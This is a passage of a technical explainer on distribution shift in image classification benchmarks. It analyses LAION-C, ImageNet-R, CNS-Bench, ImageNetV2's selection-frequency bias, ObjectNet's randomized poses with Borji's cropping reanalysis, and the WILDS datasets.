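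| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% | 67.4% |

Li and colleagues call LAION-C a covariate shift in which P(Y|X) remains the same. But they found that the geometric shapes hide about 62% of the object at the lowest intensity and 93% at the highest. The stickers are patches cut from other ImageNet photographs, so a person may correctly recognize part of an object other than the labelled one.

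The trained model's scores show that the images usually still contain enough evidence to identify the class. Li and colleagues suspect that some of this evidence is in the background. With geometric shapes, the best participant named the correct class in only 40% of the images, so annotators would give many of these images a different label or none. Longer viewing might have helped, but probably not where only 7% of the object is visible. P(Y|X) therefore stays the same in LAION-C only for images in which people can still recognize the object.

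We can't infer human accuracy on ImageNet-C from human accuracy on LAION-C, because ImageNet-C's corruptions are milder. Most of them degrade the whole picture without covering the object, so the inherited labels are probably unreliable mainly at the highest severities. An evaluator could identify the affected versions by showing people sample images from each of the 75, and then report classifier accuracy separately for the versions that people classify well.

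### ImageNet-R and the restriction to 200 classes

For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. They searched mainly on Flickr for renditions such as paintings, embroidery, origami, graffiti, tattoos, sculptures, plush toys and video-game graphics, using queries like "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators selected the images that showed the intended class, and graduate students then checked the labels. The set also includes line drawings from an earlier benchmark.

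ImageNet-R leaves out some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for several reasons. Renditions of radiators are harder to find than renditions of strawberries, and annotators would have struggled to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. Some classes, such as triceratops, already had many renditions in ImageNet.

A standard ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 scores, one for each class. To restrict its predictions to the subset, an evaluator discards the 800 scores for the other classes and takes the highest of the remaining 200. Suppose a classifier gives a cartoon of a goldfish a score of 0.45 for "comic book" and 0.30 for "goldfish". Its unrestricted answer is "comic book", which is wrong, but if that class is not in the subset, the restriction changes the answer to "goldfish".

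The same restriction has to apply to the clean images used for comparison, which Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-200. ResNet-50's error rate was 7.9% on ImageNet-200 and 63.9% on ImageNet-R, a gap of 56 points. Its error rate on clean images of all 1,000 classes is 23.9%, and using that figure for the comparison would understate the effect of the renditions by 16 points. A restricted score also overestimates the accuracy of a deployed classifier that has to choose among all 1,000 classes.

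Restricting the predictions to the 200 classes does not equalize their proportions. The collection procedure had no step to balance the classes, and the number of images in each depended partly on how many good renditions the annotators found. Some label shift is therefore likely, but it cannot account for a gap of 56 points. The clean test set has equal class sizes and an average error of 7.9%, so at most 24 of the 200 classes can have a clean error rate as high as 63.9%. For label shift alone to produce the gap, ImageNet-R would have to consist largely of images from the few classes that the network already handled badly. An evaluator can remove the effect of any label shift by averaging the per-class accuracies.

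Unlike ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R has no clean version of each image. A tattoo of a goldfish differs from a photograph of one in texture, but also in background, pose and framing. The 56 points measure the combined effect of all these changes.

### Whether a drawn dog follows the same rule

ImageNet's annotators were instructed to include "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.," according to a 2012 technical report by Jia Deng that Hendrycks and colleagues quote. ImageNet-R does the opposite by collecting paintings, drawings and other renditions. Its annotation rule therefore differs from the training set's, which might seem to make it a concept shift.

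Whether P(Y|X) stays the same in ImageNet-R depends on what counts as the label. ImageNet annotators judged whether an image was a suitable example of a class, and the correct answer for a drawing of a dog was no, whereas in ImageNet-R it is yes. For a system that must give this yes-or-no answer, such as one that searches for photographs of dogs, P(Y|X) has reversed, so the shift is a concept shift.

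ImageNet-R involves little concept shift for a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet has no class for "not a photograph", so drawings that the annotators rejected don't appear in the training data. The instruction to reject drawings changed which images are in the dataset, much as rejecting noisy scans does in a medical dataset. It did not tell annotators to label a drawn dog as anything other than "dog".

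Classes that are themselves kinds of picture are an exception. A comic page showing a dog could be labeled "comic book" in ImageNet and "dog" in a set of renditions. The labeling rule for such images has changed, unless the evaluator has excluded the competing class.

The annotators did not follow the instruction perfectly. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, with a third category for ambiguous cases. They distinguished the two mainly by texture, counting images with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They estimate that 1.2% of ImageNet's training images (about 15,000) are renditions, and at least 0.4% (about 5,000) when they count only the clearest cases. Renditions are therefore rare in ImageNet but within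 its support, although some individual styles may fall outside it.

ImageNet-R also contains some images that aren't clearly renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 of its images by hand, they judged 859 to be renditions, 119 ambiguous and 22 natural. A classifier trained on photographs will be more accurate on the natural images, so its score on ImageNet-R is likely to be somewhat higher than its accuracy on renditions alone.

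### What web-trained models have already seen

The original results for ImageNet-R suggested that whether it tests a distribution shift depends on the training data. Pre-training a ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet-21K lowered its error rate only from 63.9% to 62.8%. The error rate of a larger network, ResNeXt-101, fell from 57.5% to 24.2% after pre-training on about a billion Instagram images. Instagram contains many artistic renditions, whereas ImageNet's builders tried to exclude them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that, without examining the Instagram images, they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that network.

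Many later vision models were trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions scraped from the web. These models include versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with text and classifies an image by comparing it with the name of each class. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up 13.9% of a deduplicated version of LAION with 200 million images. The clearest renditions alone make up 7.9%, or 16 million images.

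According to the same classifiers, 64.4% of the images in ImageNet-R are renditions. To correct for the change in proportions, each rendition would need a weight of about 54 (64.4/1.2) in ImageNet, but only 4.6 (64.4/13.9) in LAION. ImageNet-R is therefore at the edge of the training support for a model trained on ImageNet, but much closer to a subpopulation shift for one trained on LAION, because renditions are already common in LAION and are just more common in ImageNet-R.

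The conditional distribution P(Y|X) is harder to compare because LAION has captions instead of class labels. Someone who posts a drawing of a dog will often write "dog" in the caption, so a web-trained model has probably learned that drawn dogs count as dogs. The difference in annotation rules between ImageNet and ImageNet-R may not exist for such a model.

In an earlier study, some of the same researchers removed LAION images that closely resembled those in the test sets, and CLIP trained on the rest still performed well on renditions. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the model had still been trained on millions of other drawings and paintings.

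They therefore removed renditions as a category. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, used 13,000 of them to train the classifiers, and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images selected as natural were natural. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They then trained the same CLIP model from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images. They tested it on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets from DomainNet, a benchmark of images in several styles, after removing from each test set the images that did not belong to its category.

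The model trained only on natural images averaged 17.8% accuracy on renditions. Replacing 13 million of those images with renditions raised the average to 40.8%, and replacing 16 million raised it to 42.1%. A model trained on a random sample of LAION averaged 39.6%. On natural test images, all four models scored between 37.0% and 39.7%. More than half of the accuracy on renditions therefore depended on training on renditions.

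The replacement results are the most informative because those experiments only exchange clearly natural images for clear renditions. The random sample differs from LAION-Natural in several ways, since it also contains many ambiguous images. The LAION-Natural results may overstate how well a model can do without seeing any renditions, because at 98% precision the dataset could contain about a million images that are not clearly natural.

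Natural images helped somewhat. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The relative loss from leaving out renditions was similar for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales. They did not test this on the hundreds of millions or billions of images used to train large vision models.

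When a model's training data is undisclosed, a high score on ImageNet-R shows that the model can classify renditions, which may be all a user needs to know. The score is not evidence that the model would perform well on a style absent from its training data.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C has the same problem. When Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions, they easily found web images with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. They argue that noise and blur are no longer a distribution shift for web-trained models. Under the definition used here, noise and blur still are a shift, because every ImageNet-C image is corrupted and most web images are not. But the training data already contains similar corruptions, so the test is closer to a subpopulation shift.

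Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions that they thought would rarely occur on the web, such as redrawing a photograph in bent vertical lines. They checked this choice in two further ways. First, they compared image features using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Second, they found that models did worse on LAION-C. This is weaker evidence that the distortions are new to the models, because a familiar distortion can also be difficult if it hides most of the object.

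The set has 273 photographs for each of the 16 classes, and each photograph appears in 30 distorted versions, for about 131,000 images. The equal class sizes create a label shift relative to ImageNet, where some of the 16 broad classes cover many more of the original classes than others. Li and colleagues compensate by averaging a model's probabilities over the original classes within each broad class. The remaining label shift has little effect on accuracy. The vision transformer in the earlier table scored 99.8% on undistorted images of the 16 classes before its extra training, and 57.3% on LAION-C.

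The best model, a large vision transformer named EVA-G, scored 67.5%, compared with 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but the two are 8.6 points apart on ordinary ImageNet images. Human scores averaged 47.0%, and the best human scores averaged 55.2%. Among general-purpose models that accept images, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% on a subset of 48,000 images.

Li and colleagues published these results in June 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced both general-purpose models several times, so the scores don't show what current models can do. Their finding that the best models matched or outperformed people also applies only to models of that time. It was true of the average over six distortions, but people were still slightly ahead on mosaics and glitches.

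A benchmark of this kind also becomes less useful over time. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but the images are public and could end up in later web collections. Once a model has trained on them, the result in the last column of the earlier table predicts its score better than its robustness to unfamiliar distortions does.

### Varying the strength of a change

ImageNet-R has no severity levels, and ImageNet-C has only five, and its changes are simple to program. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to vary more realistic changes continuously. It included eight styles modelled on those in ImageNet-R, such as cartoon, tattoo and plush toy, and six kinds of weather and airborne dust.

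They first adapted the generator so that its pictures of each class resembled ImageNet's. For each class and each change, they then trained a small set of additional weights that push the picture towards, say, heavy snow. If θ stands for the generator's weights and θ_add for the additional ones, the generator runs with

θ + s · θ_add,

where the scale s sets the strength of the change. The additional weights are switched off during the first quarter of the generation process, when the layout takes shape, so the same scene gradually fills with snow. The published set covers 100 ImageNet classes and has 32,028 images at each of six scales, including zero.

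A continuous scale lets researchers find a classifier's failure point, the smallest scale s at which it misclassifies a given image. The number of failures rose gradually with snow, whereas most failures with the cartoon style occurred at a scale of about 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have started to predict "comic book", which was possible because predictions were not restricted to the 100 classes. If so, the choice of permitted answers explains part of the sudden drop in accuracy, and restricting predictions to those classes would show how much.

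The ranking of classifiers can also depend on how strong the change is. When images were changed to a painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at a low scale and worse at a high one. An average over all severities, such as the mCE, would hide this. A user who expects only light snow should therefore compare classifiers at low scales.

In CNS-Bench the label is the class the generator was prompted to draw, so P(Y|X) depends on whether it succeeded. At high scales, the class was sometimes unrecognizable. Dünkel and colleagues built an automatic filter that removed 88% of these failures, along with 12% of the valid images. A filter based only on how well CLIP matched the picture to the class name removed 90% of the failures but 36% of the valid images. It tended to discard difficult valid images, which made a ResNet-50's loss of accuracy look smaller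 than it was. In a user study, about 1% of the images that passed Dünkel and colleagues' filter did not show their class.

Every image in the set is also synthetic, which is itself a distribution shift. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 74% of the unchanged images from the adapted generator, compared with 68% of those from the generator without the adaptation. Measuring how far each classifier's accuracy falls from its own level at scale zero removes much of this effect, but not any interaction between synthetic images and the change under study.

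## ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet: newly collected images of the same classes

ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet contain new photographs of ImageNet classes, with no added corruptions and no drawings. ImageNetV2 was meant to reproduce the ImageNet validation set as closely as possible, but classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. ObjectNet deliberately shows household objects in unusual places and poses, and classifiers lost 40 to 45 points. Most of the loss on ImageNetV2 comes from a statistical bias in how its images were chosen. Part of the loss on ObjectNet comes from a change in the question the classifier has to answer, which is not a distribution shift.

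### Rebuilding the ImageNet validation set

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning classifiers against the same 50,000 validation images, so high scores might have depended on quirks of those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to test this. They divided the difference between a classifier's old and new error rates into three gaps. The adaptivity gap is caused by tuning on the old images. The distribution gap, the only one of the three that is a distribution shift, is caused by systematic differences between the two sets. The third gap is due to chance, and with 10,000 new images it is typically no more than about one point.

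The validation set differs slightly from the training set because its images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whereas the training images come from several search engines. To test whether this difference affected accuracy, Recht and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks, each time replacing a different 50,000 training images with the validation images. On the training images that had been removed, the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring classes 92.6% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a standard ResNet-50 on the validation set and 84.7% on the new test set.

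To build the new set, they searched Flickr for the names of each class. They looked first at photographs from the year after July 2012, when ImageNet's collection ended, and extended the period for classes with too few results. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might have used models trained on ImageNet and so favoured photographs those models recognize. This gave them 208,145 candidates.

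Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw grids of 48 images with the definition of a class and selected the images that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is the image's selection frequency. Each grid also included some images from the original validation set, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for that set from the same workers.

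The team made three versions of the test set, each with ten images for each of the 1,000 classes, and drew the images differently for each version. They checked every image by hand and replaced those that were wrong or unclear. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Version | Choice of the ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
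|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the old images of that class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Any images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The images with the highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

"ImageNetV2" usually means MatchedFrequency, which matches the selection frequencies of the original images within each class. If 40% of the original goldfish images had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones had to come from that range. Each class is matched separately because selection frequencies differ widely between classes. Workers selected nearly every image of an African elephant, but they often confused the class "nail" (the fastener) with fingernails.

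### A drop that every classifier shared

On MatchedFrequency, the accuracy of the best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. A straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

If tuning on the old images had caused the drop, later networks should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, because more tuning went into them. They lost slightly less, as the slope above 1 shows. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was an unlikely explanation, although they could not rule out a loss from tuning that was about the same for every network.

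They also gave a simple model of how all classifiers could lose accuracy together. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier with skill s gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy over the whole test set is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Raising the average difficulty μ lowers the quantity inside the outer brackets by the same amount for every classifier. The published accuracies fit this fairly well. On that scale, the best network lost 0.36, AlexNet lost 0.31, and a method from before deep learning lost 0.32. Recht and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration and may not be the true explanation.

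The three versions of the test set also suggest that the change was in difficulty. They came from the same pool of candidates and had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. That gap is as wide as the accuracy range of all the convolutional networks in the study that outperformed AlexNet. Recht and colleagues therefore suspected small variations in the annotation process. But MatchedFrequency had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original set, so by that measure its images should have been no harder.

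### How noisy estimates select harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the flaw in the matching. Each image has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of this frequency. The estimate is right on average for any given image, but not for images chosen because of their estimates.

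Their analogy is a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the few fair coins that land heads each time, their recorded flips will match those of the rigged coins, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

The same thing happens, less dramatically, when a builder matches photographs. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(8,2) distribution among ImageNet's validation images, with a mean of 0.8, and a Beta(5,5) distribution among the Flickr candidates, with a mean of 0.5. (These values are invented, but the candidates were certainly worse on average, since ImageNet's builders had already discarded images that too few workers selected.) If k of n workers select an image and the prior is Beta(a,b), the expected true frequency is

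(a + k) / (a + b + n).

If 7 of 10 workers select an ImageNet image and the same share select a Flickr candidate, the expected true frequency is 15/20, or 0.75, for the ImageNet image and 12/20, or 0.60, for the Flickr image. The builder treats the two as a match, though workers in general are less likely to select the Flickr image. More workers would reduce the error but not remove it. If 28 of 40 selected each image, the expected frequencies would be 0.72 for the ImageNet image and 0.66 for the Flickr image.

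Engstrom and colleagues calculated the effect on a whole dataset for a simple case in which the candidates follow Beta(α,β) and the original images follow Beta(α+1,β). With n workers per image, the selected set is a mixture of the two distributions, where the original images' distribution has weight n/(n+α+β) and the unfiltered candidates' has weight (α+β)/(n+α+β). If α and β are both 2, the candidates' distribution makes up 29% of the mixture with ten workers and 9% with 40.

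This also explains why the averages of 0.71 and 0.73 were misleading. Recht and colleagues chose the new images using the same workers' answers that they then averaged, which made 0.73 too high. Those answers played no part in choosing the original validation images, so 0.71 was a fair estimate for those workers.

### Remeasuring the images

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers to judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, which had earlier appeared to score slightly higher than the originals but was now about 4.5 points lower. Both averages were much higher than before, probably because the team paid more and accepted only workers with good records. Selection frequency depends on the annotators as well as the image, so values from different studies are not directly comparable.

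They also found the bias in the data that Recht and colleagues had collected, so the new workers can't be its source. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts for noisier estimates. They also matched images using five workers' answers and checked the result against the remaining workers' answers, which showed that the answers used for matching overstated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

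To estimate the effect on accuracy, they asked how accurate classifiers would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies had the same distribution as the original set's. In principle, they could measure accuracy at each selection frequency and average the results using the original set's proportions, much as importance weighting corrects for covariate shift, but nobody observes the true frequencies.

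When Engstrom and colleagues treated the 40-worker estimates as exact, the average drop fell from 11.7 to 5.7 points. The remaining noise still biased that result, so they applied the jackknife, which estimates such bias by repeating a calculation with one worker left out at a time. This reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Their preferred method modelled the true frequencies as a mixture of three beta distributions, and accuracy as a smooth function of frequency. It left 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 points unexplained.

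The final figure depends on the chosen model, though Engstrom and colleagues report that it is robust to changes in the number of parameters. The jackknife estimate, which relies on different assumptions, is only one point higher. It is probably too high, because the bias shrinks with more workers in a way that the jackknife doesn't fully capture. Differences in selection frequency seem to explain more than half of the drop.

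Several things could account for the rest. Some workers select more images than others regardless of content, and the correction doesn't account for this noise. Workers' criteria may also have changed between the two collections. If so, the original images passed both the old and new criteria, while the new images passed only the new ones, which could make the original images easier. The new photographs were also slightly more recent. Tuning on the old validation set could contribute too. The correction weakens one argument against this explanation, that later networks lose less accuracy than earlier ones. It lowers the slope of the line relating new accuracy to old to 1.01 ± 0.09, which shows no clear difference in loss between later and earlier networks.

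The drop is real despite the bias, since classifiers do make more mistakes on ImageNetV2. The correction undermines the claim that the two sets are equally hard, and with it the inference that classifiers fail on images just like the ones they were tested on before. It also supports what Recht and colleagues suspected in their original paper, which named a distribution gap as the leading explanation for the drop and the subjective annotation step as the gap's likely source.

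### The type of shift in ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 has ten images for every class and the original validation set has 50, so there is no label shift between them. The shift must therefore be class-conditional, as with ImageNet-C. It arose unintentionally from the way the images were chosen, which left a larger share of photographs within a class that people find harder to match to the class name.

It can also be a covariate shift. Some photographs fit two ImageNet classes, such as one of a hammer driving in a nail. Suppose these ambiguous photographs are labeled "nail" 60% of the time and "hammer" 40% of the time, and every other photograph has only one possible label. If ambiguous photographs make up 10% of a test set, the best possible accuracy is 96%. If they make up 30%, it is 88%. The best possible accuracy falls by 8 points even though P(Y) and P(Y|X) have not changed.

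It is unclear how much of the ImageNetV2 drop comes from this kind of ambiguity. A low selection frequency can mean that the label is uncertain, or that the object is small or in an odd pose. A high selection frequency doesn't guarantee a unique label, because workers judged one class at a time and could approve the same photograph as a "laptop" and as a "notebook", which are separate ImageNet classes. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new version. In a small experiment, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for classifiers as on the old ones, which suggests that ambiguity wasn't the main problem for CIFAR-10. The researchers did not run the same experiment on ImageNet.

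P(Y|X) may also have changed slightly, because different workers labeled the images in 2018 than in 2010 to 2012, and ImageNet's publications don't give the levels of agreement that its builders required. The change is probably small, since the instructions were nearly the same and the ImageNetV2 team checked the labels by hand. The team also compared the content of each class with the original. At one stage, about half of its great white shark images showed museum models or statues, which were rarer in ImageNet, so it replaced some of them with images of live sharks. This check reduced the shift in P(X|Y).

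### ObjectNet: objects in random rooms and poses

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to change P(X|Y). People tend to share photographs that show objects in typical places and from typical angles, and a classifier can use these regularities instead of recognizing the object. The team treated the regularities as confounds and removed them by randomization.

Mechanical Turk workers photographed objects in their own homes for ObjectNet. A phone app assigned each worker one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera viewpoints, and one of 50 rotations for the object. An animated box on the screen showed the required pose, which workers matched to within about 20 degrees. The app described each object in words, almost always without a picture, so that workers wouldn't look for a typical example.

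The ObjectNet team collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, in 313 classes. About 23% of the photographs collected showed an object on a screen instead of a real one, and the team removed these because they were very easy for models to classify. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to adjust a model's parameters. Each image has a red border one pixel wide, which makes copies easier to find if the images leak into training data. Users remove the border before testing.

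ImageNet includes 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5 (2018), and found them 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet images of the shared classes. The shared classes are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so the choice of classes doesn't explain the drop.

### What the random assignment changes

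The background gives a classifier information about the object in ImageNet, but very little in ObjectNet, because the app assigned rooms at random. Suppose that 80% of the teapots in a training set are in kitchens, and that a classifier recognizes 90% of teapots in kitchens but only 50% of those elsewhere. On a test set with the same proportions, it recognizes 82% of teapots. If the test set instead places a quarter of its teapots in each of the four rooms, the figure drops to 60%, even though the classifier's accuracy in each room is unchanged.

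This is a subpopulation shift if each group is a combination of an object and a room, and every combination occurs in training. The classifier loses accuracy because the kitchen no longer predicts the teapot, so this is also a test of a spurious correlation. Some combinations, such as an upside-down chair in a bathroom, may be absent from training, and those images lie outside the training support.

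Barbu and colleagues acknowledge three ways in which the randomization is incomplete: workers hold some objects more often than others, certain classes tend to have particular colours, and some objects are easier than others to place in an odd position. ObjectNet contains only indoor objects that are safe and easy to move.

ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's even when the object, room, viewpoint and rotation are the same. A teapot in a worker's kitchen, photographed with a cheap phone in poor light, may look unlike a teapot in a kitchen on Flickr. P(X) would therefore have changed even if the app had let workers put everything in its usual place. The difference in accuracy between ImageNet and ObjectNet combines the effects of unusual arrangements and a different style of photography. Comparisons within ObjectNet can separate these effects because each image's room, viewpoint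 and rotation are recorded. For instance, an evaluator can compare teapots in kitchens with teapots in bedrooms while the style of photography stays the same.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the controls. They report that each control lowers accuracy and that fine-tuning on ObjectNet images raises it only a little. If the main problem were phone cameras or indoor lighting, fine-tuning might have helped more. These results are reasonable evidence against a simple change in image style as the main cause, but they don't show how many of the 40 to 45 points each control accounts for.

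Djolonga and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, SI-Score, by pasting cut-out objects from 62 classes onto photographs of natural scenes and varying the object's size, position or rotation. Networks trained on more images performed more evenly across all three. Pasted objects look artificial, but the experiment changes one factor at a time, which ObjectNet's comparison with ImageNet cannot do.

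ObjectNet also has some label shift, since the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet have between 55 and 284 images each, whereas ImageNet's validation set has 50 for every class. Unequal class sizes change the average accuracy by the covariance between class size and class accuracy, divided by the mean class size. Across all of ObjectNet, the mean class size is about 160 images, with a standard deviation of 44. If class accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 points, even a perfect correlation with class size would change the average by only 20 × 44/160, or 5.5 points. A real correlation would be weaker, so label shift probably explains very little of the drop.

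### When the label names one object among several

Djolonga and colleagues thought that ObjectNet went beyond a covariate shift. Because the scenes are cluttered, they argued, P(Y|X) "might be hard to define".

A photograph of a mug on a desk next to a keyboard shows three ImageNet classes, and any of the three labels would describe it correctly. ObjectNet's label is the object the worker was assigned to photograph in the app, which the image alone doesn't reveal. The probability that the label is "mug" depends on how often workers were assigned mugs and how they framed them, neither of which has a counterpart in ImageNet.

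Such a case changes the task, because the test accepts only one of several true answers without telling the classifier which object to label. This differs from a distribution shift in how the objects look, and from a concept shift, because the rule for what counts as a mug is the same. It can lower accuracy even if the classifier recognizes every object in the picture, and the remedy is to indicate the object or change the scoring, not to retrain the classifier.

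Researchers disagree about how far this applies to ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues say that the objects are mostly in the centre of the image and seldom hidden, and that many backgrounds aren't particularly cluttered. If so, a classifier that names the central object would usually be naming the labelled one. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, replied that ObjectNet scenes appear to contain more objects than ImageNet's, though he had not counted them. In his view, Barbu and colleagues confused recognition, which means naming an object, with detection, which also requires finding it first.

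### Borji's reanalysis with cropped objects

Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images from the 113 shared classes, then ran six networks on both the boxed regions and the whole images. Cropping to the box raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points when he used his own code for both. The gain was only 10 to 15 points over the whole-image results that Barbu and colleagues had published, because his networks did worse on whole images than theirs had. He suspected that they had averaged predictions over several altered copies of each image, but their code was not available to check. The smaller gain therefore compares two different pipelines, and he expected cropping to raise accuracy by more than that in the original one.

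The effect of cropping varied a great deal between classes. It raised accuracy on bananas from 27% to 70%. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost all the networks, with or without cropping, and most of the safety pin photographs showed a single pin in someone's hand.

Cropping did not eliminate the gap. Borji estimated that even a gain of 30 points over the published results would leave the networks at least 15 points worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. With a gain of 10 to 15 points, the gap would be 25 to 35 points. Like Barbu and colleagues, he concluded that ObjectNet is much harder for these networks than ImageNet.

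It would be a mistake to treat the whole gain as the effect of a change of task. A crop shows the classifier which object the label refers to, but it also removes an unusual background and makes the object larger once the network has resized the picture to its standard input. Unusual backgrounds and small objects are both class-conditional shifts. Djolonga and colleagues found that the networks they tested often did substantially better on ObjectNet when they received the images at a higher resolution. A higher resolution doesn't indicate the intended object, so the size of the objects must explain part of the difficulty. (They chose the best resolution using the test results, so the gain is larger than a user could count on.)

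But cropping also removes context that may help, such as the table under a teapot, so the change of task could matter more than the net gain suggests. A fairer comparison would crop the ImageNet images too, since a closer view might also raise accuracy there.

A more direct test would leave the images whole and accept any object in them as a correct answer. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, describes a proposal to score classifiers this way, but ObjectNet had only one label per image. He argues that allowing five guesses is a poor substitute, because a scene may contain more than five objects and a classifier can use five guesses to cover all five of ImageNet's turtle classes.

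Some of the remaining gap comes from wrong labels and from images that nobody could identify. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels on images of a pillow, a skirt and a tray, and objects that he considered extremely hard for people to recognize. Barbu and colleagues had told their checkers to reject only clear violations, so that the dataset would not favour images that are easy for humans. ImageNet's builders instead kept images on which workers agreed. The versions of ImageNetV2 also differ in this kind of selection, which probably makes ObjectNet harder in the same way. But selection can't explain most of the gap, because people reached about 95% in a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues that Borji cites. Their test was easier, though, since they named the objects in a scene rather than a single intended one.

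At least 15 of the 40 to 45 points, and perhaps 25 to 35, plausibly come from class-conditional shift, mainly unusual poses, viewpoints and kinds of object, with a small contribution from label errors. The points that cropping recovers were lost to clutter, small objects and the change of task, but we can't tell from the experiments how much each contributed.

The relevant score depends on the deployment. The cropped test resembles the task of a shopping app whose users point the camera at one item, or of a robot that runs a detector and then classifies each box, although the robot's boxes will be less accurate than hand-drawn ones. For systems that have to find the objects themselves, *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) provides boxes for 5,875 ObjectNet images in 29 categories that also occur in COCO, a standard detection dataset.

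All of these scores come from networks published before 2021 and should not be used to judge current models. Training on more data was already reducing errors by then. Djolonga and colleagues tested a large network on a group of robustness sets that included ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Increasing the number of pre-training images from 1 million to 13 million and training for ten times as many steps cut the network's errors by roughly 20 to 30% on most of these sets. As with ImageNet-R, a better score from a model with more training data may mean that the model copes better with unfamiliar images, or that more of the test images resemble those it was trained on.

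## The image datasets of WILDS, and tests of subpopulation shift

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet all test classifiers on ImageNet's classes. WILDS instead uses data that ecologists, pathologists, biologists and others collected for their own work, and splits these data by a recorded variable such as the camera, the hospital or the year. Six of its ten datasets contain images. iWildCam, Camelyon17, RxRx1 and FMoW are classification tasks, PovertyMap is a regression task, and GlobalWheat is a detection task in which the model draws boxes around wheat heads.

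### Mixtures of domains

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, describe each example by its image x, its label y and its domain d. Every domain has a fixed distribution P_d, and the training and test data are mixtures of these distributions with different weights q:

P_train = Σ q_train(d) P_d

P_test = Σ q_test(d) P_d, both summed over the domains d.

A benchmark tests domain generalization if no domain appears in both the training and test mixtures. It tests subpopulation shift if every test domain also occurs in training but the weights differ. The boundary is less sharp in practice, because a domain that supplies ten of a million training images is nearly new to the classifier. A dataset can also combine the two. FMoW's test images come from later years than its training images, but from the same five regions of the world.

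The terms "domain generalization" and "subpopulation shift" describe which domains occur in training and testing, but not how the domains differ. Suppose a developer trains a classifier at hospitals A and B and tests it at hospital C. If C differs only in the prevalence of the disease, this is label shift. If it differs only in its scanner, the shift is class-conditional, and if its radiologists follow a different guideline, it is concept shift. All three cases are domain generalization. Subpopulation shift is just as unspecific, so each dataset has to be classified separately.

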